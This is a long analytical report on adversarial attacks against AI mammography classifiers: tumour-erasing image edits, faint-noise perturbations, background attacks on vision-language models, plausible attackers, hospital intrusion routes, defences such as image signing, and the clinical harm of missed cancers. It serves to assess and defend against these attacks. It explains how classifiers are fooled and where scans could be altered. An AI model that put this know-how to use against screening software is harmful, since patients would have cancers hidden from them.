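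| Years of experience | Altered images spotted | Erased cancers spotted | Real images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% → 30% | 24% → 22% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 | 51% → 65% | 39% → 32% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 | 35% → 51% | 34% → 59% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 | 71% → 70% | 68% → 84% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% → 27% | 50% → 22% | 61% → 65% |

Before the teaching, the radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Their accuracy in telling real images from fakes was higher, between 53% and 82%, because it also counts the real images they correctly accepted. In its press release, UPMC mistakenly gave the lower range as this accuracy.

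On average, the five radiologists spotted 43% of erased cancers before the teaching session and 44% after it, so for these images the results give little support to the paper's conclusion that teaching showed promise. Two radiologists improved a good deal, two got slightly worse, and the least experienced one got much worse. Each round included fewer than 40 erased cancers, so any one radiologist's rate could be off by about 16 percentage points either way. Teaching also made some of them suspicious of real images. The radiologist with 13 years of experience spotted more fakes afterwards, but she also rejected half of the genuine mammograms. In a clinic, where nearly every image is genuine, almost all her warnings would be false alarms.

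Spending longer on an image didn't obviously help. The most successful radiologist spent about 7 seconds on each in the first mixed round, while the least experienced spent about 19 seconds and had the lowest overall accuracy.

These figures do not measure how often radiologists would miss a cancer that someone had erased, because the team never asked them to look for cancer. The task also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have made fakes easier or harder to spot. The radiologists knew that an image might be fake, which nobody expects during normal screening. But they judged single images at reduced size, without the earlier mammograms and clinical notes that might have exposed a mismatch.

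### Reading an edited mammogram for cancer

An earlier experiment in Zurich did involve cancer. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018; journal version 2019), Becker, Jendele and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on 680 images from 334 patients. This type of model learns to convert images between two collections, in this case healthy and cancerous breasts, without needing matched pairs. Three radiologists then rated how likely each image was to show cancer and whether someone had modified it. The experiment included no AI classifier, so it tested only whether the edits mislead people.

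In the first round, the images were only 256 by 256 pixels. The radiologists read 30 originals and 30 modified images, and the researchers scored their answers against each image's original diagnosis. One radiologist's AUC for cancer fell from 0.85 on originals to 0.63 on modified images, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two did no worse on modified images, but their AUCs on the originals were lower, at 0.75 and 0.67. The radiologist who did worse on modified images was also the only one who could tell them from originals better than chance, and only slightly (AUC 0.66).

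In the second round, the researchers raised the resolution to 512 by 408 pixels and used 72 images. This time all three radiologists did worse on modified images.

| Radiologist | AUC for cancer, original images | AUC for cancer, modified images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The combined drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), although only the third radiologist's drop was significant by itself. Yet all three had become very good at spotting the modified images, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97, because the generator left visible grid-like marks.

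Becker and colleagues attributed this to the higher resolution, which made the marks easier to see. But by the second round the radiologists also knew the results of the first and roughly which marks to look for, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resolution from the effect of that knowledge. In Pittsburgh, two radiologists judged images at both resolutions, and both were slightly or clearly more accurate overall on the smaller ones. The quality of the generator probably matters more than the resolution.

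In the second round, the radiologists identified nearly all the modified images but still could not judge reliably which of them had originally shown cancer. A radiologist who suspects that an image has been modified therefore needs an untouched copy or a new mammogram. The results don't give a rate of missed cancers, because the AUCs combine images with erased tumours and images with added ones.

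In 2018, Becker and colleagues did not think the technology was advanced enough for such an attack to be an imminent threat. Three years later, the Pittsburgh team was editing images with nearly 12 times as many pixels as theirs.

### Noise attacks and newer models

Several other experiments tested mammogram classifiers with faint noise. In a 2024 study of paired exams from 590 women, Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still worked on a model with adversarial training, lowering its AUC from 0.685 to 0.548. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites an experiment in which a mammography classifier's accuracy dropped to 23.9% under a perturbation of 0.004, which is about one grey level in an 8-bit image if 0.004 is the limit for each pixel.

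One recent result seems to conflict with these findings. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network on mammograms of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The network's accuracy without any defence stayed above 50% until the perturbation budget reached 5. The researchers concluded that the network had some inherent robustness and suggested that high-resolution images make attacks harder to construct.

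The two budgets, 5 and 0.004, seem to use different measures, so the numbers probably can't be compared directly. The 2025 budget of 5 appears to be a straight-line distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 spread evenly over 1024 by 1024 pixels changes each one by slightly less than 0.005. The toy classifier described earlier, which was not robust, failed at almost the same distance, 4.94. The 2025 network did hold up better than the one in the review, since its accuracy was still about 50% at a slightly larger change. But the researchers used only one type of attack, and a stronger one might have lowered the accuracy further.

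In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked much larger models than earlier studies had. These were vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The targets included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose parameters are not public, so the researchers used freely available models as stand-ins to make the altered images. They changed only the background of each image, leaving the diagnostically important part alone. No pixel changed by more than about 6% of the brightness range. A second language model scored how far the target's answer had become wrong but still plausible. On the researchers' scale, the attack scored 0.79 against one open-source model and a little under 0.5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

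The 1,000 test images included mammograms, but the scores combine them with X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of image, and they do not give a rate of missed cancers. General-purpose chatbots are also very different from the products that screening programmes use to score exams. The results are useful for breast screening because they show that an attack can change a model's answer without altering the part of the image that shows the lesion, even when the attacker has no access to the model's parameters.

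Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks, and some now specialise in mammography. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 15 foundation models on 12 sets of images from sources outside the training data. The comparison tested natural differences between hospitals and scanners, not attacks. Two models built for mammography, Mammo-FM and MaMA, did best on average, but specialised training did not consistently help, and a general vision model remained competitive. If a model's training is a poor guide to how it copes with another hospital's images, it is unlikely to predict its response to an attack well.

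As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an attack test on a commercial breast-screening product or on a foundation model built for mammography. Vendors may have run such tests privately, but until someone publishes results, buyers have no direct evidence of how easy any product is to fool.

### Would a radiologist notice?

The Pittsburgh researchers focused on edited tumours because they considered faint noise less of a threat. Noise leaves the tumour visible, they argue, so a radiologist reading the image as part of routine work may easily catch the attack by noticing that the software's answer doesn't match the image.

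The argument depends on a radiologist opening the exam, seeing the cancer, and trusting her own judgement over the software's. When AI replaces one of two readers, the remaining radiologist still opens every exam, so the argument is somewhat persuasive. When AI is used to rule out exams, the argument fails because the low score produced by the attack keeps the exam from reaching a radiologist.

Rule-out reverses the paper's ranking of the two threats. When radiologists read every exam, an attacker has to fool both the software and a person, so editing the tumour is the more dangerous method. Under rule-out, faint noise is enough, and editing takes more work without helping the attacker on the day of the exam. Radiologists in Pittsburgh spotted 29% to 71% of the altered images, but those figures don't measure protection under rule-out, because no radiologist reads the exams the software clears.

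Even when a radiologist reads the exam, she may defer to the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The readers also looked at fewer places, and for less time. Many still found the cancer, so human reading remains a safeguard, but a much weaker one than assumed in the Pittsburgh argument.

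Adversarial noise leaves evidence because if a woman later develops symptoms, radiologists who review her screening images will see a tumour that the software scored as low risk. If the tumour had been edited out of the image, they would see nothing unless an untouched copy had survived. A visible tumour would not prove an attack, though. Human readers also miss cancers that are visible in hindsight, as the estimates for interval cancers show, and so does unattacked software, so a few deliberate misses would be hard to pick out among the ordinary ones.

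### From research models to a clinic

Shandong Wu, senior researcher on the 2021 study, told UPMC that the aim was to show that "this type of attack is possible". The experiment showed this for one classifier, but the 95.5% figure is not an estimate of what would happen to a product in use.

The classifier was weak even before any attack, finding 59.5% of the 74 cancer images and missing the other 30. The researchers developed it with 4,346 images, while the commercial system in the German PRAIM study learned from more than 2 million. The classifier also judged each image separately, whereas a screening product combines the views of both breasts and sometimes earlier exams.

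A more accurate product would not necessarily resist attack better. If an edit has really removed the tumour, a better classifier should be no more likely than a poor one to flag the image, unless it detects traces of the editing. When the attack adds noise instead, a more accurate network can be more vulnerable, as some of Bortsova's pre-trained networks were. An attack also adds more harm when the product is more accurate, because more of its diagnoses would otherwise have been correct.

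The experiments also fell short of clinical resolution. The larger Pittsburgh images had between 18% and 29% as many pixels as the original mammograms, partly because the researchers' generators became unstable at larger sizes. A quarter of the cancers in the dataset appeared as calcifications, which are often tiny specks that shrinking can blur. An attacker in a clinic would need an edit that looked right at full size, at least until the software shrank the image. Newer generators have probably made this easier, but none of these experiments tested it.

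A tumour usually appears in both views of the breast, so if a product uses the highest score from any image, the attacker has to edit both views successfully. If each edit has a 95.5% chance of success and the two are independent, both would succeed 91% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a tumour that is hard to erase in one view may be hard to erase in the other, or lower, because a product could check whether the two views agree.

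The choice of threshold matters more, because the Pittsburgh team counted an attack as successful if the score fell below 0.5, not below a rule-out threshold. If an edit makes an exam look to the software like a typical healthy one, the programme would leave it unread about as often as it leaves healthy exams unread, which was nearly two-thirds of the time in AITIC and about half in the Malmö simulation. On this assumption, an edit that almost always succeeds at 0.5 would get the exam ruled out between half and two-thirds of the time. An attacker could do better by aiming for the lowest possible score instead of a typical healthy one.

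The experiments on altered images also start with an attacker who can already change a file before the software scores it. The Pittsburgh researchers had the classifier itself too, and thousands of images from the same hospital to train the generators on. They suggest that an outsider could train a generator on mammograms from elsewhere, since mammography is so common, but they did not try it.

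## Who could alter a scan, and how hospitals protect its path to the AI

To hide a cancer from a screening programme, an attacker needs a motive and a way to change the image before the software scores it. Researchers have suggested many motives for tampering with medical images, but few of them require hiding a tumour.

### Who would gain from a missed cancer

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, expect attackers to want to make money, cause harm or get faster treatment. Finlayson and colleagues focus on fraud in American health care, and add that a company might try to bias a clinical trial. The table shows how well each motive fits an attack that hides a tumour at screening.

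| Motive | Would a missed tumour serve it? | One patient or many |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance or billing fraud | Rarely, because a claim needs a disease | Either |
| Faster treatment | No, the patient wants to look more ill | One |
| Influence on a trial | Only if the attacker wants the screening software to fail | Many |
| Revenge on a named person | Only if she has a cancer at that screen | One |
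| Extortion | Yes, but the threat alone may be enough | Many |
| Sabotage or terrorism | Yes, but the harm appears slowly | Many |

Most fraud depends on making disease appear where there is none. Levy and colleagues give the example of a patient who adds a lesion to a brain scan to support an insurance claim. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a clinic altering a picture of a mole so that an insurer's software approves its removal. In mammography, attacks like these would cause false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a trial in which a company could alter images taken after treatment so that its product seems to work. Hiding a tumour might help the company, but the patients in such a trial already have a diagnosis. In a trial of screening software, few people other than a competitor would benefit from missed cancers.

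Someone who altered a particular woman's exam out of a grudge would probably have no effect, because at PRAIM's rate of about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, more than 99 in 100 have no cancer to hide. If the attacker already knew the woman had cancer, it would usually be because she had symptoms, and a woman with symptoms should have diagnostic tests instead of a screening exam.

A saboteur could hide cancers without knowing who has them. At the same rate, 10,000 altered exams would include about 60 with a cancer that screening would otherwise have found. But altering every exam would be conspicuous under rule-out, because radiologists would find their reading list nearly empty if the share of unread exams jumped from two-thirds, as in AITIC, to almost all. An attack small enough to escape notice would hide fewer cancers.

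Extortion only requires the hospital to believe that some of its scans are false. Levy and colleagues describe a criminal who alters an unknown number of scans and leaves them that way unless the hospital pays. The criminal could even be bluffing, and a hospital that can't check its images wouldn't know.

### What intruders have reached so far

To alter a scan, someone who has broken into a hospital's systems must be able to change image files, not just copy them, and must do so before the software scores the exam. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes in general terms where this could happen: in data waiting for analysis, in the systems that process images, and in data moving between systems. The paper predicts that the threat will grow as AI becomes more closely tied to image archives, triage and cloud services.

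Intruders often copied medical data in 2025 and 2026. Vital Imaging, an American company that runs diagnostic centres, reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that someone had removed files containing diagnostic results. The company noticed the intrusion in February 2025 but did not finish identifying whose data the files contained until February 2026. AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* page lists a January 2025 breach at two imaging practices in the Pacific Northwest that affected 348,118 patients.

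Attackers can also get in through a supplier. According to Shaw Local's *Hospital cyberattacks grow more sophisticated as AI lowers barriers* (2026), an intruder entered the systems of Cerner, which supplies medical records software to a hospital in Princeton, Illinois, as early as January 2025. Cerner told the hospital about the intrusion in September.

Other attackers disrupt hospital care. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, closed all 35 clinics of the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026. The centre took every IT system offline as a precaution, and doctors went back to pen and paper. In October 2026, an attack on a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, forced it to divert critical patients and replace its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's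 *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Attackers do not always want money. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* notes that Stryker, a medical technology company, described an attack on its systems as "destructive, not ransomware".

These incidents show that outsiders get deep into medical networks and can stay there for months. Ransomware overwrites files with encrypted versions, so an intruder who can run it on an image archive can change the images stored there. But none of these accounts mentions an altered scan or an attack on screening software.

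As of late 2026, no hospital, official body or major news organisation appears to have confirmed an attack of this kind on a screening programme. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), as saying "no published data exists" on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen added that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, a claim that is hard to verify without published data.

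*The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a paper on fake medical images, describes a hypothetical breach in which attackers put 47 synthetic images into a community hospital's archive and a patient had a needless biopsy. The paper clearly labels the story as hypothetical, but its details are specific enough to be mistaken for a real incident if someone repeats them without that label.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that attacks are rare. Finlayson and colleagues had found none in health care by 2019, and none are known from the several years since. But rule-out was hardly in use for most of that time, so attackers had little to gain. Hospitals also seldom compare an image with a protected original, so a successful attack could have gone unnoticed.

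### Insiders, outsiders and the model

An attacker using faint noise also needs to know something about the classifier. *CoRPA* (2025), a study of altered chest X-rays, calls it very unlikely that an attacker would have a medical model's internal details. But Levy and colleagues point out that the model usually comes inside a product that an attacker could buy and take apart. A well-funded group might manage that, though a hospital employee with a grudge probably could not. Keeping the model secret gives less protection against edited tumours than against faint noise.

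Some employees can already reach the image files. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite a survey that ranked breaches and data theft by employees among the most important weaknesses in health-care data security. A radiographer, an archive administrator or a supplier's engineer may need permission to change image files for their work. Few of them would also have the model and the skill to attack it, but someone who had both could get access with an employee's help or a stolen password.

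### Protecting each stage of the path

A computer called a gateway sends each mammogram from the PACS to the AI software, which may run in the hospital or in the supplier's cloud. SIIM describes imaging machines, archives, AI applications and cloud services as a tightly linked system in which a single weakness can expose patient data or interrupt care. Each stage needs its own protection, but none of these protections is complete.

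| Stage | Main controls | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine | Locked rooms, approved software only, a signature on each new image | A change made before signing |
| Network | Encrypted transfer between authenticated devices, separation from office systems | A change at either end of the connection |
| Archive | Least privilege, logs, checks on stored images | Misuse by someone with permission to change images |
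| AI gateway or cloud service | Signature check before scoring, limits on supplier access, logs | A change after the check, or to the model or the score |

Encrypted transfer uses the same technology that secures web pages. With certificates installed, each device can confirm the other's identity, and an intruder on the network between them can't read an image or change it undetected. Eichelberg and colleagues note that the DICOM standard has supported this since 2000 and that a gateway can add it for machines too old to support it. Encryption protects the image only in transit, so an intruder inside the archive can still alter it before it is sent to the AI.

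The DICOM standard describes encryption, signatures, user authentication and audit messages but requires none of them, as Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*. They scanned the internet in October 2025 and found 1,780 DICOM services with authentication flaws. Of all the exposed medical systems they found, including those that handle other kinds of records, 94.4% did not support encrypted transfer.

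Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) began another internet scan in January 2026, which they describe in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. They found 3,979 unencrypted DICOM services that accepted connections from strangers. That count excludes decoys and other false signals, whose removal cut the apparent exposure by 39%. About half of the services showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and warning their owners led to only modest improvement.

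Neither count gives the share of hospitals affected or the number of services that belong to screening programmes. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues tested only whether a service would accept a connection, so they did not establish that a stranger could have altered images on it. But their results show that some operators leave out basic protection, so a programme that plans to use rule-out should check the settings on its own equipment rather than assume it uses the protections the standard allows.

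Network separation puts imaging equipment on a different part of the network from office computers, so an attacker who gets in through a malicious email has no direct route to the archive. Eichelberg and colleagues criticise much of the research on image security for treating the hospital's internal network as safe. They think that assumption was sensible 20 years earlier but no longer is. Separation also can't be complete, because the AI gateway needs a connection to the archive and often to the supplier.

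Under least privilege, each person and piece of software has only the access their work requires. For rule-out, these limits should extend beyond the image files, and few accounts should be able to change the threshold or edit a score. The screening programme should also limit who can submit images for scoring outside the normal workflow, to make black-box attacks harder. These limits do not stop a person whose job includes the permission, or an intruder who has stolen that person's password.

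Logs record who opened, changed or sent a file. They make misuse easier to trace and help a programme work out which exams it must reread after an attack, but they don't block anything. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that the log server is an attractive target, so the people who manage the archive should not be able to erase the logs.

Supplier controls cover the part of the path outside the hospital. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports the view of Chen and his co-authors that AI and cloud systems can make imaging more efficient but also "create weak points". *JACR Cybersecurity Expert Panels* (2025) argues that radiology practices and vendors must work together on security. A hospital can restrict a supplier's remote access, ask for proof that each software update is genuine, and set a deadline in the contract for reporting intrusions. The Cerner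 breach shows the value of such a deadline. Some duties are also law, as in Germany, where large hospitals had to meet national IT security requirements by 2019. But a hospital can't monitor a supplier's internal network, and an intruder there might change the model to lower scores without altering any images.

### Signing images at the machine

A signature check is the control best suited to adversarial images, because it detects even the smallest change. The X-ray machine computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and encrypts it with a private key stored only on the machine to create the signature. Before the AI scores the image, the gateway recomputes the hash and uses the machine's public key to check it against the signature. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a different hash, so the check detects faint noise, erased tumours and rotated images equally well.

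Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals sign images wherever they can and verify the signatures before any analysis. Finlayson and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which the hospital stores a hash when the image is captured and later compares it with the data that reached the algorithm. The stored hashes need strong protection, because an attacker who can replace both the image and its hash will pass the check.

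Signatures protect an image only between signing and checking, although Levy and colleagues write that they can "provably guarantee" that nobody has tampered with it. A compromised X-ray machine will put a valid signature on an altered image. An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything, and one who controls the computer that runs the AI can change the image after the check.

Signatures are also easy to remove. Eichelberg and colleagues note that if a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can strip the signature from an altered one. A programme can guard against this by sending any exam with a missing or invalid signature to radiologists instead of ruling it out. Radiologists would then have more exams to read whenever an old machine or a technical fault leaves images unsigned, which could cancel much of the labour saving at a site with older equipment.

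Legitimate processing can also make a signature check fail. Compressing an image changes its pixels, and removing the patient's name before sending a file to the cloud changes her identifying details. DICOM allows a signature to cover only part of a file, so a hospital could sign the pixels alone. But that signature would stay valid if a genuine image ended up under another woman's name, so the programme would need a separate way to confirm whose image it is.

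Hospitals seem to use DICOM signatures very little, although no recent survey appears to have measured their use. The DICOM standard introduced them in 2001. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed slow adoption to the lack of a widespread system for issuing and validating keys. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues found that very few imaging machines could sign images and there was still no well-accepted standard for managing the keys in a PACS environment. Vendors didn't offer signatures because hospitals didn't ask for a feature that most of their equipment couldn't use. Levy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some scanners supported signing.

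A hospital doesn't have to wait for every vendor to act. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal for a small computer that sits beside an X-ray machine and signs each image as it leaves. This protects the image from that computer onward, but not before. They also discuss watermarks, which hide a code in the pixels and are harder to remove than signatures. But watermarks reduce image quality, and a network trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked images might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. This makes them a poor choice for a classifier that may already react to faint patterns.

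### Would an attacker choose something easier?

Anyone who can alter mammograms before the AI scores them could probably also delete them, change reports or lock the archive with ransomware. None of those attacks requires knowledge of the classifier. Under rule-out, an intruder in the results system could lower the score without altering the image.

FBI figures cited by Healthcare in Europe support this objection. They show 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American health-care organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical infrastructure sector. The objection is nearly decisive for criminals who want money, because locking a hospital's systems puts it under pressure within hours, while hiding a tumour creates no pressure until someone reveals it.

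The usual argument for guarding against altered scans is that the change can go unnoticed for years, whereas a hospital soon discovers ransomware. A deleted scan also leaves a gap, so the programme can invite the woman back. If someone has changed only the AI's score, running the software again on the stored mammogram will reveal the mismatch. But if someone has altered the stored mammogram itself, the software will give the same low score again.

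There is little direct evidence on how long such an attack would last. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* estimates that it would take 6 to 12 months to detect a hypothetical attack in which an insider with access to the archive makes a pneumonia detector miss disease in certain groups of patients. That estimate is a judgement, and it concerns corrupted training data, not altered scans. The screening interval is a better reason to expect a long delay. Invitations in Britain are three years apart, so a cancer hidden at one screen could stay hidden for much of that time.

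The reply is correct about detection, but few attackers would benefit from going undetected. Terrorists want publicity, and extortionists have to reveal what they have done to demand payment. Secrecy is mainly useful to an insider who wants to do harm without getting caught, or to a hostile state that is willing to wait. An attack that hides cancers is therefore much less likely than ransomware in any given programme. Nobody has the data to calculate a precise probability, so any such figure in a safety assessment would be a guess.

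Ordinary intrusions still matter for rule-out, because the hospital has to decide afterwards whether it can trust the images scored while the intruder was inside. Suppose a site screens 30,000 women a year, leaves the same share of exams unread as AITIC did, and learns of an intruder after eight months, roughly the delay in the Cerner case. It would have about 13,000 unread exams to check. If it had kept protected hashes from the X-ray machines, it could quickly find any images that had changed since capture. Without them, radiologists might have to read all 13,000, and even then they could miss a tumour that someone had erased.

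## What a missed cancer costs the patient and the programme

If rule-out misses a woman's cancer, she gets the same letter as a healthy woman. The cancer is found when she notices a symptom or attends her next screen, which is one to three years away depending on the country.

*Severity and risk factors of interval breast cancer in Queensland, Australia* surveyed 3,326 women with breast cancer, of whom 2,145 had previously had a negative mammogram. In 69.8% of those 2,145 women, the next mammogram found the cancer. The other 30.2% had interval cancers, which surfaced within 24 months of the negative result. Many of the Queensland cancers were probably not yet visible at the negative mammogram, so a cancer that was visible but missed by rule-out might surface sooner than these figures suggest.

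The Radiological Society of North America's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* describes a 41-year-old woman who had a negative screen and came back ten months later with a lump. It was a grade 3 invasive cancer, the grade that tends to grow fastest. A human reader had missed the cancer, and software later gave the old images high scores. If software had wrongly cleared the exam instead, her diagnosis would have been delayed by the same ten months.

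A normal result can lengthen the delay if the woman trusts it too much. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, a systematic review, found that after an all-clear some people blamed new symptoms on the earlier harmless diagnosis, and others were unwilling to see a doctor again. With breast symptoms, the false sense of security sometimes lasted for many years. This evidence is indirect because it concerns people who had already had a false alarm, whereas most screened women have no symptoms. It is also largely qualitative and doesn't show how many women delay.

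*Association of symptoms and interval breast cancers in the mammography-screening programme* (Singh, Miettinen and colleagues, 2018) found that Finnish women who reported a lump at their screening visit were 3.7 times as likely to have an interval cancer as similar women without symptoms. Software that scores only the images takes no account of a lump that a woman mentions to the radiographer, so a programme that uses rule-out would need to send her for a human assessment whatever her score.

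### Stage, treatment and survival

Interval cancers are more serious on average than cancers found at screening. In Queensland, they had 3.5 times the odds of being late-stage and 2.4 times the odds of being high-grade. They were also more often triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the receptors that hormone treatments and some other targeted drugs act on.

A delayed diagnosis can also mean harsher treatment, even if the woman lives as long as she would have otherwise. *Aggressive primary treatments with favourable 5-year survival for screen-interval breast cancers* found that women with interval cancers had more mastectomies and that two-thirds had chemotherapy. Most screen-detected tumours were localised, and surgeons could usually conserve the breast and follow up with radiotherapy.

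*Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a review of European studies, gives ten-year survival of 86% to 90% for screen-detected cancers and 58% to 70% for interval or symptomatic ones. Part of that gap arises because doctors count survival from the date of diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if treatment changes nothing. Suppose a woman will die in 2038 whenever her cancer is found. She survives for ten years if screening finds it in 2028, but eight if she finds it herself in 2030. The two-year difference is called lead time.

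Tumour biology also widens the gap in outcomes between interval cancers and those found at screening. Fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between screens, while slow ones stay small long enough for a screen to find them. Many interval cancers would have been dangerous whenever doctors found them. An adversarial image hides a cancer that screening would otherwise have caught, so the woman probably starts with a better outlook than the average woman with an interval cancer and loses some of that advantage while her cancer goes undiagnosed.

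Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues (2024), in *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany*, measured how much of the survival gap between screen-detected and symptomatic cancers disappears after correcting for lead time. They used cancer registry data on 32,169 women aged 50 to 69 and compared deaths from any cause in the two groups. Using a published estimate that tumours are detectable for just under four years before they cause symptoms, they subtracted the expected lead time from each screened woman's survival.

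| Correction | Death rate after screen detection, relative to symptomatic detection |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Lead time | 0.36 |
| Age, stage and grade | 0.50 |
| Lead time, age, stage and grade | 0.84 |

With other estimates of the detectable period, the 0.84 figure ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The true effect of a delay probably lies between 0.36 and 0.84. The lower figure also reflects differences in tumour biology, and in wealth between women who attend screening and women who don't. The higher figure leaves out much of the harm, because it compares women whose cancers had reached the same stage, and a delay does most of its harm by letting the cancer reach a later one. The data are also limited, because the registry had no record of how doctors had found the cancer in 40% of the women and did not separate interval cancers from other symptomatic ones.

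*Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials*, an American analysis, looked at interval cancers separately. Women whose cancers appeared within a year of a negative mammogram died of breast cancer at 1.69 times the rate of women with screen-detected cancers, after adjustment for tumour type and other factors. Further adjustment for tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes reduced the ratio to 1.34, which was no longer statistically significant. As in Germany, much of the difference lies in how far the cancer has advanced, which a delay can change.

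Randomised trials avoid the problems of lead time and biology because they count deaths among all the women invited, no matter how doctors found the cancers. Schumann and colleagues cite a 2013 review of such trials, which found that screening reduced mortality by 19%. The trials are good evidence that earlier detection saves lives, but they compared a whole screening programme with no screening, so they cannot show how much harm one missed cancer does.

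### What the software misses without an attacker

Any cancers hidden by an attack would add to those the software already misses. A South Korean team ran mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers through a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG, and reported the results in *Radiology*. The software missed 154 of the cancers, or 14%, according to Yee in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. The miss rate varied with the cancer's molecular subtype, which is based on the receptors a tumour carries.

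| Subtype | Main feature | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminal | Has hormone receptors | 17.2% |
| Triple-negative | Lacks hormone receptors and excess HER2 | 14.5% |
| HER2-enriched | Has too much HER2, a growth-promoting protein | 9% |

In RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, researcher Sung Eun Song explained that luminal cancers make up about 70% of breast cancers and often look subtler on a mammogram. The cancers the software missed tended to be small and low-grade, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists judged 62% of these missed cancers suspicious enough to act on, although radiologists had also missed about a third. Dense breast tissue was the most common reason for a miss.

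The 14% counts cancers whose exact location the software did not mark. Exams with such cancers can still score well above a rule-out threshold, so the figure is not a miss rate for rule-out. Without an attack, the software misses more of the smaller, less aggressive cancers and catches 91% of the HER2-enriched ones. An attack on random exams would presumably hide cancers of every kind, so a cancer hidden by an attack could do more harm on average than an ordinary miss.

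The retrospective Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss comes closer to measuring rule-out. Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial model on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams and found that it would have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The model reached an AUC of 0.93 for cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, and giving it a woman's earlier images made no significant difference.

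Such simulations can be too optimistic about the exams that radiologists still read. An earlier Norwegian study, *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations* (2022), assumed that radiologists would detect every cancer the software selected. Solveig Hofvind, one of its researchers, warned in RSNA's *AI Shows Potential in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* that this might not happen in real screening. The article also shows the mammograms of a 60-year-old woman with an invasive cancer that radiologists had found but the software had scored 1 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is the lowest.

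### Gross, net and adjusted misses

The 2.7% counts only cancers that radiologists had found, and it gives rule-out no credit for any extra cancers they might find in a shorter reading list. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a way to keep these counts apart. For any rule-out threshold, a programme needs four numbers from old exams with known outcomes:

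- *G*, the cancers in exams that the software would rule out
- *B*, the part of *G* that radiologists had missed too
- *H*, the cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining exams
- *r*, the share of *H* that they would find if they read only those remaining exams

The gross number of misses is *G*. The net number is *G* − *B*, which excludes cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway. The adjusted number is *G* − *B* − *rH*, which also subtracts the cancers in *H* that radiologists might find because they have fewer exams to read, because a larger share of those exams contain cancer, or because they know the software did not clear those exams. Dividing each number by the number of exams ruled out gives the corresponding false omission rate, the chance that a woman with a ruled-out exam has a missed cancer.

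Bernstein and colleagues applied the framework to 114,229 exams from the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within a year of 864 of them. The researchers scored every exam with Mirai, an open-source model. At a threshold of 0.20, the software would have ruled out 85,220 exams, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of those cancers, so the software would have added 141 misses. Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers in the remaining exams. If they now found 30% of those, or about 20, the net increase would be 121.

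The table uses the paper's counts to show how the result changes with the threshold and *r*. A minus sign means rule-out would reduce the number of missed cancers.

| Threshold | Exams unread | Net misses | Adjusted, *r* = 10% | Adjusted, *r* = 30% | Adjusted, *r* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | −3 | −32 | −88 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 17 | −9 | −60 |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 55 | 34 | −8 |
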